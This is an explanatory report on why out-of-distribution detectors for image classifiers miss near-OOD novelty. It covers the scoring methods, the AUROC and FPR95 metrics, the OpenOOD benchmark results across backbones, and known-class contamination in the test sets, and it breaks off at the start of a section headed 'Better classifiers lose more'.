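# Why out-of-distribution detectors miss novelty close to the training data

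## How a detector decides that an image is unfamiliar

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. ImageNet-1K, the list used in much of the research on this subject, has 1,000 classes, such as sea lion, bagel and burrito, but none for "something else", so a classifier trained on it gives one of those 1,000 names to any picture. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the premise behind such training the closed set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as if nothing else existed.

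An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a novelty score for each image and flags the image as unfamiliar when the score exceeds a threshold. Depending on the application, the system may then call in a human, steer a machine towards a safe state, or withhold the prediction. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the field's name to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016). The 2016 paper also introduced the simplest detector still in use.

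An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and conditions that the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Most benchmarks consider only content, so they count an image as OOD if it shows none of the training classes. Suppose a classifier's classes include sea lions but not fur seals or written digits. Under the benchmarks' rule, a fur seal on a rock and a page of digits are OOD, while a badly out-of-focus sea lion is ID. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the rule strictly, so even a sea lion in the background makes a picture ID.

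The fur seal and the digits are examples of semantic shift, where the picture shows something whose correct label is not on the list. The blurred sea lion is an example of covariate shift, where a known class looks different but keeps its label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes the two shifts in terms of probabilities, with X for the image and C for its class. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(C|X), while semantic shift changes P(C|X) but not P(X). This description of semantic shift is an idealisation, since photographs of a new animal nearly always change P(X) too. The paper also notes that the usual large tests combine both shifts. For example, when an ImageNet classifier is tested on photographs from the scene collection Places, both the categories and the style of picture are new.

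Definitions in the literature conflict on whether a detector should flag the blurred sea lion. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the largest benchmark in the field, counts such an image as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should classify it as one. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes count known animals that look very different from the training photographs as OOD, including breeds missing from those photographs. Whether a flag on the blurred sea lion is a false alarm or a success therefore depends on the definition. The benchmarks mostly follow the first definition, and this report also treats images with covariate shift as ID.

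Fur seals are near-OOD for this classifier, meaning that they resemble a training class, and the page of digits is far-OOD. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this distance. For classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sort the test sets by content, counting other small photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sort its test sets by how well detectors had done on each one. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard to detect", and the sorting itself guarantees some difference in detector performance between the two groups.

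A neighbouring field, open-set recognition, works on almost the same problem. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines its task as classifying known classes accurately while detecting unknown ones. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) limits the field to semantic novelty, whereas OOD detection covers every kind of shift. Open-set researchers typically train on some classes of a dataset and hold out the rest, which usually produces near-OOD tests. OOD researchers take their unfamiliar images from other datasets. When Wang, Vaze and Han ran each field's methods on the other's tests, methods that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, so the two literatures are probably separate more for historical reasons than because their problems differ.

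### What the scores read

A classifier network works in two stages. The backbone, ResNet-50 for example, turns the image into a long list of numbers, the feature vector h. A final layer then compares h with a learned weight vector for each class i and gives that class a logit, zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

All six scores below are post-hoc, meaning they can be computed from a finished classifier without retraining it. They use values from different stages of this pipeline. A higher score always means a more novel image here, though many of the papers reverse the sign. Two metrics recur in the comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher novelty score than a random ID image, so guessing gives 50%. The miss rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD images accepted when the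 threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline reads only the top probability:

novelty = −maxᵢ pᵢ

Detection by maximum softmax probability (MSP) relies on the classifier spreading its probability over several classes when an image is novel. Often it doesn't. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, because the exponentials in the softmax turn a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty. Real digits received still higher confidence, and the AUROC was 90%, so MSP was usable for ranking images even though it was a poor estimate of probability.

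A detector that uses MSP can also mistake a familiar image for a novel one. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed that many classes in a list of a thousand look alike, and that the classifier divides its probability among them. A clear photograph of a dog whose breed is hard to name therefore gets a low MSP, and thus a high novelty score. The fur seal may well get a high MSP and a low novelty score if sea lion is the only class that resembles it, because no other similar class would share the probability.

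**Maximum logit.** The remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed is to skip the softmax:

novelty = −maxᵢ zᵢ

A classifier with three classes might give one image the logits 12, 6 and 3, and another 7, 1 and −2. Each logit is five lower for the second image, but softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so both images get 99.7% confidence. The maximum logit keeps the difference, 12 against 7. Using it as a score assumes that a novel image produces weak evidence for every class, even when the evidence clearly favours one. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the pattern behind this: the average logit is often similar for ID and OOD images, but OOD images have a lower maximum and higher values elsewhere.

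How much the maximum logit improves on MSP depends on the kind of novelty. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50 trained on 365 types of scene, and the average AUROC was 76.0% with MSP and 85.8% with the maximum logit. The largest gain was on computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. It rose from 61% to 64% on 69 other types of scene, which were the only new classes in the test of the same general kind as the training data.

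**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

novelty = E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest term dominates the sum, so energy is a smoothed version of the maximum-logit score and rests on much the same assumption. The logarithm of the MSP equals maxᵢ zᵢ + E. For a familiar image, maxᵢ zᵢ tends to be high and E low, so they partly cancel and the MSP loses some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN, a collection of street-view digits, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

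They also argue that energy tracks how probable an image is under the training distribution, since training lowers the energy of training images. This seems too strong as a guarantee. The training loss depends on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit for an image changes its energy without changing those probabilities. The loss itself therefore doesn't fix the level of the energy from one image to the next. Support for the score comes instead from an empirical tendency. Wang, Vaze and Han found that ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and a longer vector usually means a larger top logit. They suspect that this is why maximum logit and energy do well across benchmarks.

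**Mahalanobis distance.** The next two scores leave the logits aside and ask where the feature vector lies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training images through the network and compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how features scatter around their class means. A new image gets its squared distance to the nearest mean, in units of that scatter:

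novelty = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

A deviation of a given size counts for more along a direction in which training features vary little than along one in which they vary a lot. The formula models the classes as Gaussian clouds of identical shape, with novel images outside all of them. Lee and colleagues motivate it with a theorem that if features form such clouds, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Softmax probabilities do not imply Gaussian features, however, and they say only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

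Their main results also depend heavily on two additions: a small perturbation of the input and a weighted combination of distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP missed 68% of house-number images, the plain distance missed 45%, and the distance with both additions missed 4%.

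**Nearest-neighbour distance.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on such features, and the features of each class failed it. Their score does without the clouds. It scales every feature vector to length one, u = h/‖h‖, stores these for the training images, and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest stored neighbour:

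novelty = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, so a few stray training images close by do not make a novel image look familiar. The scaling discards the vector's length, a signal that probably helps the logit scores. The method can then compare only directions, and Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that OOD images lie relatively far from ID data.

On one CIFAR-10 classifier and five OOD sets, with detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average miss rate was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis miss rate ranged from 6% on one set to 84% on scene photographs. Training the classifier to pull images of the same class together lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11%. The same detector missed 39% of images from CIFAR-100, whose small object photographs are much more similar to those in CIFAR-10.

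**ViM.** Scores that read only logits have a blind spot, and so do scores that read only distances. A ResNet-50 compresses 2,048 feature values into 1,000 logits, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can move without changing any logit. Conversely, a score that measures only how odd a feature vector is takes no account of which class it resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, combine the two kinds of information in four steps:

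1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the bias terms bᵢ drop out.
2. Find the directions along which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside them is its residual, r.
3. Multiply the residual's length by a constant α, chosen so that on training images the result is on average as large as the top logit.
4. Treat α‖r‖ as the logit of one extra, imaginary class, and take that class's softmax probability as the novelty score:

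novelty = exp(α‖r‖) / (Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) + exp(α‖r‖))

ViM's score ranks images in the same order as α‖r‖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the energy score plus a scaled residual. It therefore relies on a looser assumption, that a novel image should either produce weak logits or have features in unusual directions, and a strong enough signal of one kind can make up for the lack of the other. With one large ImageNet classifier, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the best competing method. The residual alone did worse on iNaturalist's plant photographs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the fine distinctions between classes needed for such images. ViM can still miss a novel image that produces strong logits and a small residual, as a picture of a fur seal might.

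### What the error rates mean

AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping which group is called "positive" and also reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

The other common measure, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR95), lacks this property, and papers disagree about which images count as positive. Bitterwolf et al., Liu et al., Sun et al. and Lee et al. treat ID images as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images, so their FPR95 is the miss rate, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. Zhang et al. treat OOD images as positive. They set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD images, so their FPR95 is the false-alarm rate, the share of ID images that the detector flags. If a paper doesn't specify which definition it uses, an FPR95 of 40% can mean either that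 the detector accepts 40% of OOD images or that it flags 40% of ID images.

Engineers need only familiar images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them. But to set a threshold that catches 95% of novel images, they need a sample of the novel images the detector will encounter, which nobody has before deployment.

In a toy model that connects these measures, the novelty scores of ID images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of OOD images follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD score exceeds a random ID score. The difference between the two scores is normal with mean d and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID images, and the share of OOD images below it is Φ(1.645 − d).

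| Separation d | AUROC | Miss rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 36% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 74% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rule of thumb, which they call debatable, that rates an AUROC between 70% and 80% as "fair". The detector in the bottom row is in this range but misses three in four novel images. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that hardly any working system could use because they flag a third or half of all familiar images.

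In this model, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection equals the miss rate at 95% acceptance because the two curves have the same shape. If the OOD scores instead have twice the spread, with d = 2, the AUROC is 81%, the miss rate at 95% acceptance is 43%, and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection is 90%. A mix of novel images, some obviously unfamiliar and some only subtly so, could easily produce such scores.

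Real scores are not normally distributed, so the AUROC does not determine the miss rate. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score raised the AUROC only from 90.9% with MSP to 91.9%. Under the toy model, that gain would lower the miss rate from 40% to 37%, but the measured miss rate at 95% acceptance fell from 51% to 33%.

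## The gap that OpenOOD measures

A detector's score depends on which unfamiliar images it is tested on, and for years each research group chose its own. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) criticized some papers for reporting results only on the datasets where their method did well, and also objected that scores on some popular tests had already passed 99%. It put 35 methods into one codebase and ran them on the same tests. Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023, and papers from 2026 still use its test sets.

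### How the benchmark is built

The 2022 version has nine parts. One concerns defects in industrial products, and four each split a single dataset into known and novel classes. In the remaining four, a classifier learns one whole dataset (MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K), and images from other datasets serve as the unknowns.

Yang and colleagues sorted those other datasets by style. A near set differs from the training data only in content, while a far set also looks obviously different. For the digit classifier, small grey pictures of shirts and shoes are near-OOD because they share the digits' plain background. Colour photographs are far-OOD.

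This version had two weaknesses. Each method ran only once, so nobody could tell how much the scores varied by chance. Some methods also learn from sample OOD images, and the classes in those images overlapped with the classes in the test. Zhang and colleagues write that this overlap silently turned detection into an ordinary classification problem.

Version 1.5 drops the digit classifier and adds ImageNet-200, a cheaper benchmark with 200 of ImageNet's classes. Its standard tests are as follows.

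| Training classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. The far sets include iNaturalist, which has plant photographs, and OpenImage-O, which has general web photographs. Two other benchmarks add corrupted and restyled images of known classes, which make most detectors do considerably worse.

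Zhang and colleagues removed images that showed known classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet, although some remain in SSB-hard. They also excluded two older test sets because resizing artefacts made detection trivial.

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the k of the nearest-neighbour score, and several earlier papers chose them using the test images. For tuning, OpenOOD version 1.5 provides separate validation images, with novel classes that do not appear in the test. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source. For ImageNet-1K, they are 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD source.

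The roughly 40 methods include post-hoc detectors, special training procedures (with and without sample OOD images) and data augmentation. On the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method and averaged the results. On ImageNet-1K they mostly used publicly available networks, so those scores come from a single training run. Scores on ImageNet-200 usually varied by a few tenths of a point between runs, so differences of that size on ImageNet-1K probably mean little.

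The near and far scores are averages over the test sets in each group. Every set counts equally, so NINCO has as much weight as SSB-hard, which is eight times larger.

### Near and far scores on ImageNet

The table shows the AUROC of five post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. The two not yet described, ReAct and ASH, alter the feature vector before computing an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH sets most values to zero and rescales the rest.

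| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 9.2 |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 16.3 |
| ViM | 72.08% | 92.68% | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 71.10% | 90.18% | 19.1 |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% | 17.6 |

ASH scores 10.5 points higher than MSP on far-OOD images and 2.2 points higher on near-OOD images. Given a random familiar image and a random far-OOD image, MSP ranks the two in the wrong order 15% of the time and ASH 4%. With a near-OOD image instead, MSP gets the order wrong 24% of the time and ASH 22%.

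ViM and nearest neighbours do much better than MSP on the far sets but worse on the near ones. This pattern is common. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, 14 beat MSP on the far sets, but only six beat it on the near sets.

Zhang and colleagues describe near performance as roughly proportional to far performance, but improving more slowly. The proportionality seems to come mostly from detectors that do badly on both. Among the 15 post-hoc detectors in their table that at least match MSP on the far sets, the correlation between near and far AUROC is about −0.1, so far scores barely predict near scores in this group.

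In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) reran 18 post-hoc detectors using OpenOOD's code. To catch 95% of far-OOD images with a ResNet-50, MSP has to flag 51% of familiar images and ASH only 20%. To catch 95% of near-OOD images, MSP has to flag 66% of familiar images and ASH 63%. No practical system could discard two thirds of its normal inputs, so ASH is hardly more usable than MSP on near-OOD images at this setting.

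Zhang and colleagues say progress has been slower on near-OOD detection because it is harder and because earlier researchers mainly used far sets to design and evaluate their methods. The second reason is plausible, and OpenOOD 1.5 still tunes its ImageNet detectors on images from a far source.

But the tuning images seem to matter little. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports results for ReAct and ASH with settings chosen on held-out ImageNet classes instead. With a ResNet-50, ReAct's near AUROC was between 76.9% and 77.6%, depending on how many classes were held out, and ASH's was 78.2%. These scores are almost identical to those from OpenOOD.

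A bias towards far sets could still affect how researchers design detectors, but it probably explains only part of the lag. SSB-hard and NINCO have been part of the standard benchmark since 2023, yet none of the other detectors in Shin and Kim's rerun, including ones published in 2024 and 2025, beat ASH's near score on ResNet-50. The bias could explain more of the lag if the designers of the newer methods kept optimising for far sets.

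### How much depends on the sorting

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how well detectors had done on them, so some gap was guaranteed. The 2022 version of OpenOOD, which sorted by style, gives an idea of how much this matters. It counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, but version 1.5 counts both as far. The AUROCs below are from Shin and Kim's rerun with a ResNet-50.

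| Test set | Group in 2022 | Group in version 1.5 | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | not included | near | 72.09% | 72.89% |
| NINCO | not included | near | 79.95% | 83.45% |
| Textures | far | far | 82.43% | 96.90% |
| OpenImage-O | near | far | 84.86% | 93.26% |
| iNaturalist | near | far | 88.41% | 97.06% |

If iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were moved back to the near group, leaving Textures as the only far set, MSP's gap would shrink from 9.2 points to 1.1, and ASH's from 17.6 to 10.2. The size of the gap on ImageNet therefore depends partly on the grouping, and a figure such as "17.6 points" is meaningful only for these particular test sets.

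The lack of progress on the near sets is harder to dismiss. MSP, the oldest detector in the table, already does worst on SSB-hard and NINCO, so sorting by MSP scores alone would have produced the same two groups. But that sorting would not have forced the later gains to be smaller on the near sets. ASH improves on MSP by 14.5 points on Textures and by more than eight on each of the other far sets, but by only 3.5 on NINCO and 0.8 on SSB-hard. The gap also remains without SSB-hard, which still contains some known objects. Between NINCO and the far sets, it is 5.3 points for MSP and 12.3 for ASH.

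The groups overlap in difficulty more than their labels suggest. Relative Mahalanobis++, a recent variant of the Mahalanobis distance, scores 81.4% on NINCO and 81.2% on Textures with the same ResNet-50. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a detector that had the lowest average false-alarm rate among a dozen methods on Swin-T, a small transformer network. When set to catch 95% of the OOD images, it flags about as many familiar images for Textures, which consists of photographs of bare surfaces, as for NINCO (43% and 42%). The rate is 15% for iNaturalist and 70% for SSB-hard.

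The near and far groups differ in where their images come from, as well as in how closely their classes resemble the training classes. Zhang and colleagues included in each near group a set from the same source as the training images, to keep differences in style small. For ImageNet, that set is SSB-hard. The far sets come from other sources, so a detector can do well on them partly by picking up differences in style. OpenOOD's averages cannot separate this effect from the effect of class resemblance.

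Changing the test sets also changed the ranking of the methods. In the 2022 results for ImageNet, nearest neighbours had the highest near AUROC (80.8%), followed by ViM (79.9%), while MSP had 69.3%. In version 1.5, nearest neighbours and ViM are both below MSP. This is probably due in part to ImageNet-O, one of the near sets in 2022. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of images of novel classes for which a ResNet-50 has high confidence in a known class, so a score based on a ResNet-50's confidence, such as MSP, was bound to do badly on it.

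### Small or reversed gaps on CIFAR

For CIFAR, the near/far grouping depends on what the images show, so the gap isn't built into the labels, and it is small. On CIFAR-10, MSP scores 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far sets, while nearest neighbours scores 90.6% and 93.0%.

On CIFAR-100, MSP does better on the near sets, with 80.27% compared with 77.76% on the far sets. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The energy score shows the same reversal, with 80.9% near and 79.8% far. Scores that use the position of the feature vector do better on the far sets. The Mahalanobis distance has 58.7% near and 69.4% far, and ViM, which combines features and logits, has 75.0% and 81.7%. This may be because digits and textures give this classifier unusual features but still produce a fairly strong logit for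 one of its hundred classes.

Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether a classifier's training objective affects this gap. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four objectives. Cross-entropy, the usual one, rewards a high probability for the correct class. Prototype loss pulls images towards a learned centre for their class. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and average-precision loss rewards ranking the images that belong to each class above those that don't.

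| Objective | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

The gap is about three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on ImageNet-200 with every training objective. On CIFAR-100, it is close to zero or reversed with three of them. The size of the gap therefore depends more on the benchmark than on the objective. Genç and colleagues paired each objective with a score suited to it (triplet loss with nearest-neighbour distance, for example), so their comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But the large gap on ImageNet-200 is not limited to classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

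The gap is small wherever researchers defined "near" by content, but this is weak evidence that resemblance hardly matters, because the near sets for CIFAR aren't very near. CIFAR-10's classes include aeroplanes, birds and trucks, and Zhang and colleagues count pictures of bottles and apples as near because they too show specific objects. An apple resembles a truck much less than a fur seal resembles a sea lion. The CIFAR results mainly show that small photographs of other objects are about as easy to detect as digits and textures.

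A detector's rank on one OpenOOD benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. ASH, the best of the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, scores only 75.3% on CIFAR-10's near sets, 13 points below MSP. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, scores 92.7% on those sets, but its near score on ImageNet-1K is 76.5%, about the same as MSP's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark, and they suspect that inconsistent evaluation in earlier papers is partly to blame.

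Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample OOD images, has the best near score on CIFAR-100, 88.3%. Those samples resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. On the far sets, which looked quite different from the samples, it scored 81.4%, below several methods that used no OOD images. Zhang and colleagues infer that outlier data help mainly when they resemble the test images.

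### The same detectors on newer backbones

Shin and Kim's rerun covers the ResNet-50 and two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives near and far AUROC for eight of the 18 detectors. Mahalanobis++ scales the feature vectors to length one before measuring distances. The relative version also subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, so the score reflects only what distinguishes one class from the rest.

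| Detector | ViT-B/16, near / far | ResNet-50, near / far | Swin-T, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5% / 86.0% | 76.0% / 85.2% | 76.8% / 86.3% |
| Energy | 62.4% / 79.0% | 75.9% / 89.5% | 73.2% / 81.3% |
| ASH | 53.2% / 51.6% | 78.2% / 95.7% | 46.5% / 44.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9% / 90.7% | 68.6% / 90.3% | 71.4% / 89.2% |
| ViM | 77.0% / 92.9% | 72.0% / 92.6% | 75.3% / 93.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.0% / 92.7% | 55.4% / 74.1% | 75.2% / 91.5% |
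| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% / 93.3% | 74.7% / 95.1% | 78.9% / 93.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.1% / 92.6% | 75.8% / 85.2% | 79.7% / 92.4% |

The best near score among all 18 detectors is 80.1% on ViT-B/16, 78.2% on ResNet-50 and 79.7% on Swin-T. The best far scores, in the same order, are 93.3%, 95.7% and 93.7%. ASH ranks first on ResNet-50 and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance ranks first on both transformers, but the best near scores on the three models differ by less than two percentage points.

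Of the 54 combinations of detector and backbone, 51 have a lower near score than far score. The exceptions are ASH on both transformers and GradNorm on Swin-T. All three score near or below chance, so their reversed gaps don't show that they detect near-OOD images well. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a better detector either. On ResNet-50, MSP has the smallest gap of all 18 detectors because its far score is low.

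Zhang and colleagues had expected transformers to detect novel images better because they classify known ones better (about 81% correct, compared with 76% for ResNet-50), and the two abilities often go together. They suspect that existing detectors don't suit transformers, since most were designed for convolutional networks such as ResNet. ASH's sharp drop and the plain Mahalanobis distance's rise from 55% to 79% both support this. Yet even the detectors that work well on transformers are only a point or two better on near sets than ASH is on ResNet-50.

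The baseline scores are easy to reproduce. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists a near-OOD AUROC of 73.52% for MSP, the same as Shin and Kim's figure for ViT-B/16, and 80.09% for the original relative Mahalanobis distance, compared with their 79.99%. Papers that share code and networks should agree this closely, so the match is better evidence against clerical errors than independent confirmation of the finding.

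Some newer methods improve about equally on near and far sets, depending on the backbone. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) changes how the network summarises an image. Such networks normally average each feature over all positions in the image, and DAVIS either adds the feature's spread over those positions or uses its maximum instead. On ResNet-50, this lowered the miss rate at 95% acceptance by 8% on far sets and 2.6% on near sets, relative to the best earlier method. The reductions were 25% on far sets and 26% on near sets with Swin-B, and 17% and 12% with ConvNeXt-B. The slow progress on near sets is therefore clearest for ResNet-50, which is also the backbone researchers have used most in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K comparisons.

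### The highest near scores and their training data

OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online in June 2023, and its page lists no later news. Finding the best current near-OOD score therefore means comparing individual papers, and that score depends heavily on the backbone's training data.

For backbones trained on ImageNet-1K alone, the highest near AUROC in the version 1.5 paper is 82.16%, from ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image. Shin and Kim reach 81.6% on Swin-T by adding a signal designed for near-OOD images to an existing detector. The first score is about six points above plain MSP on the same type of backbone, and the second is about five points above. Both are still more than ten points below good far scores.

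Backbones trained on more data can do better. Zhang and colleagues added a simple classifier for ImageNet's classes to DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection. The combined model beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size on both near and far sets. CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text, improved far detection substantially, but its near results were mixed.

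In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight backbones. The best AUROC on SSB-hard was 92.7%, from ViM, apparently on a large transformer called EVA02-L. By this measure, most of the gap has closed, since no single detector in Shin and Kim's rerun exceeded 73.1% on SSB-hard with ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16.

But EVA02-L was trained first on unlabelled images, then on the labelled classes of ImageNet-21K, and only then on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard's 980 "novel" classes come from ImageNet-21K, so the backbone has probably learned to tell many of them apart, possibly from the same photographs, even though the final classifier has no label for them. The score of 92.7% shows that such a backbone can recognise classes that were later removed from its label set, but it is much weaker evidence about classes that were never in its training data.

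Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new test set from ImageNet's own validation images. Earlier annotators could not assign 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The team examined each of these and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray. These images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector gets little help from differences in photographic style.

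On this set, the best detector on any of the eight backbones still accepts 64% of the novel images when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It uses DINOv3-7B, a successor to DINOv2 with about seven billion parameters. With ResNet-50, the best detector accepts 80%. With EVA02-L, the miss rate on this set is 3.8 times the rate on NINCO, so the NINCO rate is roughly 20%.

The new set is hard partly because ImageNet's labellers had already mistaken every image in it for a known class, so it isn't a random sample of new classes. Still, it shows that the high score on SSB-hard doesn't carry over to every kind of near-OOD image, even with the largest backbones.

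## Known objects in the supposedly novel test sets

Detectors get some of their lowest scores on SSB-hard, which has the most labelling errors of any test set in OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark. Many of its supposedly novel images show one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as a miss. Labelling errors could therefore explain part of the gap in scores between near and far test sets.

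Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets. They counted any image with a visible ImageNet object as ID and left out unclear cases. The table shows the results for the sets in OpenOOD 1.5. NINCO is at zero because the same team removed every such image when building it.

| Test set | Group in OpenOOD 1.5 | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
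| SSB-hard | near | 41.6% |
| NINCO | near | 0% |
| Textures | far | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | far | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the sampling error is up to about five points, so the true share for SSB-hard is probably between 37% and 46%. Some older test sets are worse, with shares of 59.5% for the scene photographs from Places and 57.0% for Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi. Papers that used these sets were therefore testing detectors mostly on images containing known objects.

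### How known objects get in

Bitterwolf and colleagues call this fault "contamination" and distinguish two forms. In categorical contamination, a class in the test set is the same as a training class or a subset of it. For instance, SSB-hard has a class for rainbow lorikeets, and ImageNet-1K has one for lorikeets. In incidental contamination, the class is new but a known object also appears in the picture. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and the "striped" images in Textures often show a zebra.

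Categorical contamination is hard to filter out automatically. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. The obvious filter, which drops every class above or below a training class in that tree, misses cases such as "police dog". WordNet doesn't place "police dog" above or below any dog breed, although most pictures of police dogs show German shepherds, which are a training class. Software that could reliably find such cases would itself have to be a very good OOD detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore conclude that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand.

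### Better classifiers lose more

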